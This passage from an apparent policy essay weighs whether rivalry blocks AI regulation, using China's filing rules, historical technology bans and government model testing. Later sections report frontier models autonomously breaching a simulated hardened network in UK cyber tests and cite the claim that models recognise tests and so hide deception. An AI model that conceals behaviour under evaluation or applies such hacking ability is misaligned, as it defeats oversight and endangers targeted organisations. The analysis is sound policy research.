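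MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* ranks the Measures among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history. Chinese AI experts had called for major changes to the requirement to guarantee that training data was true and accurate. A large model learns from billions of pieces of text, far more than any company could check. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) cites the cost of the three-month deadline and describes the softer wording as probably the result of consultation with the industry. The comment period closed on 10 May. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng use public statements by companies and lawyers to infer what they probably told the regulator.

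Foreign competition also mattered. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Toner predicted that the data clause would leave Chinese developers struggling to keep pace with foreign ones. MERICS thinks the CAC gave way because its security-first approach conflicted with China's technological and geopolitical ambitions. Those ambitions fall under R in the condition B > R + D. But the changes also saved companies money when the government wanted growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, followed by a loosening of restrictions to revive the economy. The Measures date from that later period, so rivalry was probably only one reason the CAC gave way.

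Beijing dropped demands that would have made models harder to build, but it left the bans on political content, which protect the Communist Party, almost intact.

### Labels, artificial companions and larger fines

The Measures contain few new penalties. Officials apply existing laws where they can. Where no existing law applies, they may warn a company, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Suspension is the strongest of these penalties, because a chatbot that goes offline loses its users to competitors. Officials may also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms.

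An amended Cybersecurity Law increased fines when it took effect in January 2026. The maximum is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to the Longterm Wiki. That is close to the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. The law's new article on AI provides for research support and better monitoring of risks but sets no detailed duties for developers.

Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add both a mark that people can see or hear and hidden information that software can read, and online platforms must check for them. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that AI enforcement intensified in late 2025, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names the labelling rules as a main reason it intensified again in 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC punished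 the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so the regulator pursues large companies too.

Rules on humanlike AI had a more visible effect. In April 2026 the CAC issued measures for services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service bots and workplace assistants are exempt. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that, before the measures took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would switch off the customised agents users had created on Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's best-known chatbots. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories. The CAC's notice lists one humanlike service that completed filing in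 September or October.

Three of China's largest technology companies gave up a feature people liked as a new rule approached. They could do so without weakening their position in the race for more capable models, since artificial companions contribute little to AI research.

### Training, internal use and dangerous abilities

A Chinese developer can train a model of any size without filing it. The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a developer may also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Zou and Zhang find that the Measures deal mainly with risks from public services, especially the safety of information content. The OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside the Measures, though China's general laws on hacking and network security would still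 have applied.

The exemption is limited because a company that later launches a public service must have used lawful training data and protected personal information, so the rules also apply to training to some extent. The Measures contain no provision on publishing a model's weights for others to download. A developer that publishes weights but runs no service may therefore not have to file, but a company that builds a public chatbot in China on those weights must.

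In 2026 officials began paying more attention to dangerous abilities, mostly through guidance and plans. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that authorities had started building a safety test for large models, covering concerns such as data leaks and false answers. In September the CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends to agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance with no penalties of their own.

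In November, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and a research academy under the industry ministry, signed a pact on developing AI agents. Its eight measures include better security and faster deployment in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The pact is voluntary, like September's White House accord. China News Service's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the industry ministry also intends to tighten control over which AI agent devices may connect to the network. That would regulate the devices customers buy but not the training of the models inside them.

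Courts may also put some pressure on developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that holds the provider of a software model liable only if the provider was at fault. An official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous. The standard is stricter for robots and other physical machines.

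The most ambitious plan would extend regulation much further into development. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), AiSeek's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes safety standards that would apply from the time a company develops a system. The standards respond partly to the fear that AI could escape human control. Beijing also plans legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. The report gives no date. If the standards become binding, they could slow the work that matters most in the competition with the United States. The filing requirement mostly doesn't affect that work.

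### Companies, courts and local governments

In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu argues that China's local governments and technology companies have far more freedom to act than outsiders often assume when they picture a single state whose companies simply obey. Wu also reports that the Communist Party had cells in more than 92 percent of large companies by 2023.

The central government judges local officials more by whether they meet its targets than by how they do it. Shenzhen encourages companies to bring AI products to market quickly and accepts looser oversight, while the city of Beijing gives more weight to public services and social stability. About 50 companies were developing models when Wu wrote. A company that dislikes the rules in one place can look elsewhere for a gap in the rules or a friendlier government. Wu thinks the central authorities always had the power to control local governments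 but lacked the capacity to use it effectively.

Local courts add to the unevenness. A court in Shenzhen gave Tencent, one of the city's largest companies, the copyright in an article its software wrote. A court in Beijing later gave the copyright in an AI-generated image to the person who used the model. Wu also cites a study of online shopping cases from 2019 to 2021, most of which went to a special court in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. That court held Alibaba's shopping site Taobao liable in only 1 percent of its cases. Platforms may have been right in many of these disputes, but Wu sees both a home advantage and growing deference to companies that write and enforce their own rules.

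D is therefore not zero in China. Companies there can influence a mayor without financing an election campaign if the mayor needs their investment to meet a target, and a court that depends on local officials may also favour those companies. This resembles capture, although Beijing can overrule the local government when it notices and cares enough to intervene.

It is less clear how much of this applies to filing. Wu's examples come mainly from copyright, online commerce and industrial policy. The central CAC also handles the last stage of a filing, which limits how much a provincial office can favor a local company. Registration leaves more to local discretion. Yicai's headlines from November show Beijing adding 106 registered services in one announcement and Shanghai adding five in another, but Beijing may have had more applicants or waited longer between lists.

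### Whether filing shows that rivals can regulate

China offers a good deal of evidence that rivalry is compatible with strict rules. Since 2023, its government has required companies to get approval for public chatbots before launch, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American models. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests that China already has the means to block the release of a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

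Filing does not restrict training, so a developer can keep improving a model while it waits for clearance. We would therefore expect Chinese research to keep up even if the procedure were slow, which makes the models' progress weaker evidence about the procedure's effects than it seems. Waiting for clearance might make China look further behind in comparisons of released models. The models' progress also doesn't show what would happen if Beijing required a licence for large training runs.

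A sceptic can also argue that the rules exist to protect the party, so even stricter ones would be little evidence about safety. The Jamestown Foundation warns that "political security" settings can remain in Chinese models after foreign developers adapt them. On this view, B is unusually large in Beijing because it includes political control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 9, of which 7 comes from controlling what people read, while R is 4 and D is 1. The government acts because B exceeds R + D, which is 5. If it cared only about safety, B would be 2 and it would not act. China's filing rules would then be compatible with the claim that rivalry blocks safety rules.

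The low D in the example is realistic, despite the local bargaining that Wu describes. A Chinese company cannot pay for a campaign to replace the legislature. It can take a regulator to court, but Wu notes that the courts lack independence from the party and that private citizens cannot meaningfully challenge administrative decisions. If an American regulator imposed a test of political opinions, a company could almost certainly get it struck down in court.

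Chinese officials also regulate to protect users, even when large companies lose popular features as a result, so the sceptical view that the rules are all censorship goes too far. MERICS points to rules against digital addiction among children and to official concern about scams and drug prescriptions written by AI. The measures on AI companions also restrict products that pose little obvious threat to the party.

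China's experience shows that a government in a technological race can bind its own companies, but it also suggests that such a government avoids rules that would slow its most advanced research. Beijing has so far exempted training and internal use, the activities that matter most to the race, and the United States does much the same.

China has an advantage if its leaders decide that frontier models are too dangerous to release freely. Officials already test services before launch, and they can demand technical information and suspend a service. They could add questions about pathogens or hacking to the assessment without having to get a law through a divided legislature. It is less certain that they could judge the answers. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, doubted in the DigiChina forum that the CAC's content regulators had the technical knowledge to evaluate even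 the chatbots of 2023.

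## Past cases of governments halting or slowing hazardous commercial technologies

In some other industries, governments have gone further than Beijing has with AI, and a few stopped a technology at home while a foreign rival continued with it. Six twentieth-century cases suggest when governments do this.

### An airliner that Congress stopped paying for

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had already agreed to build Concorde, the Soviet Union was developing the Tu-144, and Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six Concordes. *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists in politics, recounts that Kennedy wanted Congress to pay for the effort needed to "maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft".

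Airlines ordered 122 of the American supersonic planes, according to HistoryLink. But costs rose, and opponents campaigned against sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, which NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* called a "possible death blow". Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, which LCV's *SST* (1971) puts at $134 million for continuing two prototypes. Boeing's project ended, with 7,500 layoffs.

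Both foreign planes went into service, but neither recovered its cost. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. The lead that Kennedy wanted to protect was worth little, though nobody could be sure of that in 1971. It was also unusually easy for Congress to stop the American plane by ending its funding, because the government was paying for most of the development, whereas private investors pay for frontier models.

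Two years later, in 1973, the government banned civil supersonic flight over the country because, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), officials could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. The ban also applied to foreign rivals. Concorde could fly at full speed across the Atlantic to New York but not from New York to Los Angeles, which made the European lead less valuable.

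American officials now want to lift the ban, partly because of foreign competition. In June 2025, the president signed an order called "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", which directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to repeal it. The FAA's June 2026 proposal would allow flights whose boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the ground. The FAA argues that newer flying techniques can keep booms from reaching the surface. The House passed a bill to the same effect on 24 March 2026. Its sponsor said that it would stop the country from falling behind "foreign adversaries" (Office of Congressman Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026). The FAA's rule was still pending in late August (DLA Piper, 2026).

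### Geneticists who stopped before anyone was hurt

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. No accident had happened, but they worried, for example, about making bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Researchers appear to have kept to the moratorium until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

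The National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and required sealed laboratories for others. Scientists who ignored them could lose federal grants, and Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have bound these companies, but passed none. Officials relaxed the guidelines as the experiments came to look safer.

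Little money was at stake when scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter calling for the pause, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and insulin from its modified bacteria was on sale by the end of 1982. The Soviet Union, a military rival, was using the new techniques in a secret weapons programme to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. Restraint among Western geneticists did not prevent this, but hardly anyone in the West knew about the programme, so it did not push them to race.

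People have tried to repeat Asilomar for AI. The Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference on AI principles and in 2023 called for a temporary pause. Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise the institute for copying the weaknesses of the original Asilomar, in which experts regulated themselves. The call for a pause also had less effect on its signatories than Asilomar had on its participants. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that Elon Musk supported the pause and then started an AI company.

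### Drug approval after thalidomide

Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept returning the application as incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. She still had not approved it by November 1961, when German doctors linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where the manufacturer had given doctors samples.

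Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was close to failure when newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress unanimously passed a stronger version less than three months later. Since then, companies have had to prove in controlled trials that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, and wait for FDA approval, however long it takes. The law also gave officials control over experiments on people. A reader commenting on *What we’ve learned so far from our Technological Temptations* suggests that drugs are a better comparison for AI than nuclear power because the rules cover research and development as well as the finished product.

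American drug makers had strong competitors in Germany and Switzerland, but the law did not put them at a disadvantage at home, because foreign companies had to pass the same tests to sell there. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, although other economists thought part of the decline had different causes. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a more extreme example of caution. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

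### A spray can ban nine years before the treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. Although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, the United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs starting in October 1978. Other propellants and simple pumps were cheap, one large manufacturer had already switched, and many shoppers had stopped buying the old cans. Companies kept using CFCs for cooling and foam, where they had no easy replacement, and world production grew again in the 1980s.

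European CFC producers had not faced the same restrictions as American ones, which feared that Congress or the courts would impose more. In 1986 the American industry's main association accepted the idea of international limits, partly because the alternative might be stricter rules for American companies alone. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries. Members also agreed not to buy CFCs from non-members, so a country could not profit for long by refusing to join.

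A national rule on CFCs came before the international treaty and gave the companies it affected a reason to support one. This suggests that AI rules may not have to wait for an agreement with China. But the CFC rule cost companies little, and no government saw CFCs as a source of military power.

### Reactors after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody is known to have died. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, then ordered changes to equipment, training and emergency plans at every plant. A Long Island utility spent about $6 billion on a reactor that never operated commercially because local officials would not take part in an evacuation plan.

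The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up a decline in American nuclear construction that had already begun. Demand for electricity had slowed after 1973 and borrowing had become expensive, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. In 1973 the government forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. They supplied about 20 percent, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes.

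The United States gave up most of its commercial nuclear industry during the Cold War, while the Soviet Union and France were rapidly building reactors. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority over the navy's reactors or the weapons laboratories, and the country went on building nuclear submarines. It could therefore restrict the commercial industry without giving up military uses of nuclear technology. That would be harder with AI, since the national security agencies use models from the same few companies that serve the public.

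Germany went further and closed its working reactors. A 2010 law had extended the plants' lives, and Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on whether protests can slow AI, puts the extra profits energy companies expected from it at about €73 billion. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, huge protests and losses to the Greens in state elections led Chancellor Angela Merkel to reverse course. Germany shut its last plants in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy scarce. By then the government had agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, a small part of the profits they had expected.

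### Fifty years of leaded petrol

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. Ethanol worked too, but nobody could patent it. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing the compound, and several cities and states banned leaded gasoline. The manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales the next spring while the US Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926 his committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, and the industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

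No foreign power would have gained from an American ban. But the harm to the public was slow and hard to see, unlike the deaths at the refinery, and no federal agency could regulate what went into petrol until the Clean Air Act of 1970. Carmakers planned to meet the act's exhaust limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so General Motors, once a part-owner of Ethyl, now needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 the court upheld the limits by a single vote, accepting that the agency could act on a serious risk before it had proof of harm. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. A ban on selling leaded petrol for cars took full effect in 1996, more than seventy years after the refinery deaths.

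### What the six cases have in common

| Technology | Main dates | Instrument | Commercial stakes | Foreign rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | 1971 and 1973 | End of public funding, then a ban on overland flights | 122 orders; 7,500 jobs lost | Britain and France; Soviet Union | Halted; repeal of the ban under way |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 to 1976 | Voluntary moratorium, then conditions on grants | Small at the time | Soviet Union, in secret | Short delay, then growth under rules |
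| New drugs | 1962 | Approval before sale | The whole drug industry | Commercial only | Lasting control; fewer new drugs |
| CFCs | 1978 to 1996 | Spray can ban, then a treaty | Major product for large chemical companies | Commercial only | Phased out |
| Nuclear power (US) | From 1979 | Licensing and safety orders | Dozens of planned reactors | Soviet Union and France | Hardly any new plants for decades |
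| Leaded petrol | 1925 to 1996 | None that lasted, then limits on lead | Nearly all petrol sold in America | None | Half a century of delay, then a ban |

The longest delay came in the one case without a foreign rival, while Congress and regulators restrained airliners and reactors in the middle of the Cold War. These cases count against the idea that rivalry between states always prevents binding rules, and they show that peace between states does not produce such rules. They do not show that rivalry is harmless, because R in the condition B > R + D was probably modest in all six cases. For example, nobody in Washington held a doctrine that the United States must dominate in supersonic airliners.

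The number of producers only partly explains how these cases turned out. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made an agreement easier to reach and to police. But a single company controlled the lead additive in gasoline, and it used its position to dominate the research on its own product. The small number of frontier AI developers could similarly make rules easier to agree on and enforce, but it could also let those companies dominate the research on their own products.

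Visible harm mattered a great deal for drugs and somewhat for reactors. But geneticists paused some recombinant DNA experiments without any visible harm, and the US banned CFCs in most spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Rules on lead and CFCs became much easier to pass once some companies could gain from them, or at least lose little. Carmakers wanted unleaded petrol, and makers of spray cans had other propellants. Frontier AI developers are also divided, and Anthropic funds campaigns for safeguards. But a customer who wants the most capable model has no safe substitute except a weaker model.

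A competent regulator seems to matter most when the danger is uncertain. When Kelsey first refused to approve thalidomide, she knew only that the evidence for its safety was poor, not that it caused birth defects. The law let her refuse on those grounds, as long as she renewed the refusal every 60 days. In 1925 nobody in the federal government could make Ethyl prove that leaded gasoline was safe.

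Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions is necessary. The six usual explanations (visible harm, few producers, substitutes, a competent regulator, a weak or divided industry, and no rival) can each be present or absent, which gives 64 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most six of them. Several of the conditions also tend to occur together, as a competent regulator and a divided industry did with lead.

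### AI Impacts and its critics

The research group AI Impacts has studied the related question of when people give up a valuable technology out of concern for others. By 2023 its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had investigated three cases. One was nuclear power, where the group's list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates annual losses from restraint of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives, mostly because other power stations pollute more. Another was geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which scientists and campaigners have kept largely to theory. The third was deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

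AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by enforceable rules. If Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA, it would have faced far more than a fine, because doctors would have shunned it. The essay also finds that regulators' bias towards delay, which free-market writers complain about, helps them resist pressure even when enormous sums are at stake.

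AI Impacts itself raises the strongest objection to these cases, which is that a technology can be worth trillions to society but little to any company that might develop it. An earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. If so, nobody passed up very large profits. AI developers, however, expect to keep a good part of what their models earn. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Muddling Along* adds that they can train and sell a model within about a year, far sooner than a utility can profit from a reactor.

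The choice of cases is a further problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples in which people held back, which can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is. If 50 technologies caused public disasters and governments halted only five of them, a disaster would lead to a ban one time in ten, but a list of just those five would make bans look like the usual result. The six cases above have the same weakness, since all of them ended in some restriction. Including social media, cigarettes and fossil fuels might have made restraint look less common.

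In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people usually underestimate how often states hold back from a technology, because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they dropped, such as most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. People also assume that abandoned projects could never have worked. The supersonic airliner's poor economics, for example, are much clearer now than they were to the airlines that ordered it. But Maas warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier, such as a long wait before the first profitable use.

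Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI business, disagrees. In *The Coming Wave* (2023) he compares AI with the printing press and other technologies that spread through the whole economy, and concludes that "proliferation is the default". Harrison answers that a delay can be valuable even if the technology eventually spreads. Suleyman himself describes a long delay, in which Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years. Harrison also thinks that most of Suleyman's examples are poor guides to an industry of a few giant companies, because lone inventors developed them. In the comments on Harrison's essay, a reader objects that none of Harrison's own examples faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replies that fossil fuel and nuclear companies also had a great deal at stake.

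Another reader, reviewing Grace's essay on the Alignment Forum, complains that most arguments for slowing AI would apply equally well to technologies that turned out to be harmless. The history of nuclear power lends this some support. The United States stopped building reactors, but people kept dying from coal smoke, so a successful halt can still be a mistake.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

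A ban on CFCs in spray cans affected products such as deodorant and hairspray. A broad rule on AI would face far more opposition, because AI already helps with programming, medicine and many other things. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would be closer to the earlier cases, though inspectors may find it hard to tell from outside what a data center is doing. AI Impacts points out that training a dangerous model could look much like updating a search engine, whereas people nearby would notice a reactor being built.

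AI also differs from nuclear power in that a regulator can close a power station years after it opens but can't recall published model weights. Heninger responds that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because inventions come from a few places that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. When American reactor research slowed, other countries mostly went on using old designs. An experimental Chinese reactor, for example, is modeled on one that ran in Tennessee in the 1960s. Chinese AI developers also copy American work, but China has many more AI researchers than most countries ever had reactor designers.

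Slower sales held back reactor technology because companies learn to build cheaper plants by building more of them. Frontier AI developers can learn a great deal from a model they never release, so a rule that restricted only release would probably hold back AI less.

AI also changes faster than legislatures have usually acted. Congress took eleven months to pass the drug law after thalidomide's dangers became known in Germany, the quickest of these responses. The genetics guidelines took almost two years and the spray can ban more than four. Even eleven months is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China in AI. Governments can act much faster by order, as with the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026, but only if a suitable law already exists.

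The danger from past technologies mostly grew with the number of reactors or spray cans in use, so a rule that stopped nine-tenths of them removed most of the danger. AI Impacts notes that if a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, regulators as successful as those in the nuclear industry might still fail to prevent it.

Training frontier AI models depends on equipment that very few companies can supply. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Heninger thinks this makes AI easier to regulate than many earlier technologies, since only a handful of companies would have to cooperate. Better training methods may eventually reduce the number of chips needed, but he expects such progress to slow during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere. The Ethyl Corporation had similar control over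 the supply of leaded petrol, but for fifty years no government used that to restrict the fuel.

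## Whether governments can evaluate AI models and enforce rules on their developers

At the FDA, Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because its manufacturer had to send her its evidence and wait for an answer. Officials who test frontier models in Washington and London see a model only when its developer agrees to show it to them, and they have no power of their own to forbid its release. To bind its developers, a government would need people able to judge a model and a way to make companies wait for their judgement, and better relations with China would provide neither.

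### Who does the testing

Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that Bloomberg calls the UK AI Security Institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The only recent staff figures are about 200 staff, including roughly 100 technical experts. They come from a weak source, Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), which is a machine-generated summary of an interview.

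CAISI started with much less money. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic now takes in that much in about 65 minutes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computer networks, has far more expertise in hacking than CAISI. But Executive Order 14409 directs the NSA to measure only models' cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

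| Body | Known resources | Power over developers | Access to models | Example of published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million to set up its predecessor in 2024 | None of its own | Voluntary agreements | Assessment of Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200 staff, half of them technical | None | Voluntary agreements | Report on a simulated company network, December 2026 |
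| EU AI Office | 140 staff, 40 of them on safety | Can demand information and access; the Commission can fine and order recalls | By legal demand if necessary | Code of Practice, written with outside experts, 2025 |
| NSA | Classified | None under the June order | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None on its AI benchmarks, which are classified |

The strongest legal powers therefore belong to an office with 40 safety staff, while the most experienced testers have no legal powers at all.

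Each of these bodies faces several developers that employ thousands of people and have spent months with a model before any official sees it. The bodies need fewer resources than the developers, however, because they do not have to build the models they test. A dozen attempts at the British institute's hardest hacking test cost about $2,000 in model usage. Designing the test is the expensive part because it takes skilled work, and a government could afford much more of that work than any now buys.

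Government testers spend some of their time assessing models from rival states. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well a Chinese model turns known software weaknesses into working attacks. Such work helps officials estimate R, the harm from falling behind a rival. If the rivalry eased, CAISI could spend more time on American models, though a verified agreement would also give it foreign developers to check.

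### A network that took five months to build

The British AI Security Institute's report of 1 December 2026 is a good example of what a state body can do. In April the institute had found that Claude Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

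The institute then built harder networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

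From 10 to 13 November the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It also ran two older OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. To get in, the models guessed at possible weaknesses, tested those guesses, and wrote or fixed software when they needed it. Testers had not observed this kind of original research on the earlier networks. Its head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

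Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution about this result. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary version probably could not do the same to a real company. But the safeguards do not protect against someone who steals the weights, or against a developer's own agents if the developer runs them without safeguards.

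Irregular, a private evaluator, had already used different tests and found a similar jump in hacking ability from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

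The British result had no effect on whether OpenAI could sell GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had launched about two weeks before the report came out. OpenAI had itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute agreed. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was addressed to the organisations that might be attacked, because NCSC had no power over the developer.

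### Finding the training run

Suppose a law bars developers from using or releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until officials have tested its ability to hack. To enforce this law, officials must first know that the model exists.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU still requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing its threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will pass it. California's law uses the 10^26 threshold but does not require developers to announce a run when it starts.

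Governments can use chip sales records to check what companies report. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. It is hard to hide the purchase of that many chips or the electricity they use. But sales records show only who has the chips. A developer that owns a million of them, mostly to serve customers, could finish the run in three days, and an inspector looking at the electricity bill might not notice.

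The training threshold is also a poor measure of danger. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes research showing that agents can do harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power during the test. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still become dangerous when someone runs it with more computing power.

### Getting access, with American agencies first

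Once officials know about a model, they need to examine it. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the evaluation results. The EU AI Office can demand access to models, including their source code, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

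Access can also be too shallow. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that watching a model's answers is no longer enough to detect behavior such as deception, because models can tell when they are being tested. White-box access also lets testers examine the model's internal workings. Developers reasonably object that each outsider with this access could leak their most valuable secrets.

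The British institute's access to new models depends on the American government as well as on the companies. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2026 the White House asked the same two companies not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan relays a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and to secure American systems before partners received the models.

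Anthropic appears to have complied, at least for a time. It did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to selected American organisations. But the institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November, so the request did not end British testing.

The American argument has some merit. If a model can break into hardened networks, every extra organisation that holds it adds risk, and a government will want to repair its own computers first. But 30 days of American testing can use up all the time before a launch, so the British would start testing only after the model's release. Conner says it is unclear whether the White House's unpublished testing framework lets companies share models with foreign governments at all.

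Britain is an American ally and has no frontier developer of its own to promote, so the request shows that competition between states can obstruct oversight even where nobody fears losing a race. Better relations with China would not give the British institute a right to see American models.

### Models that recognise a test

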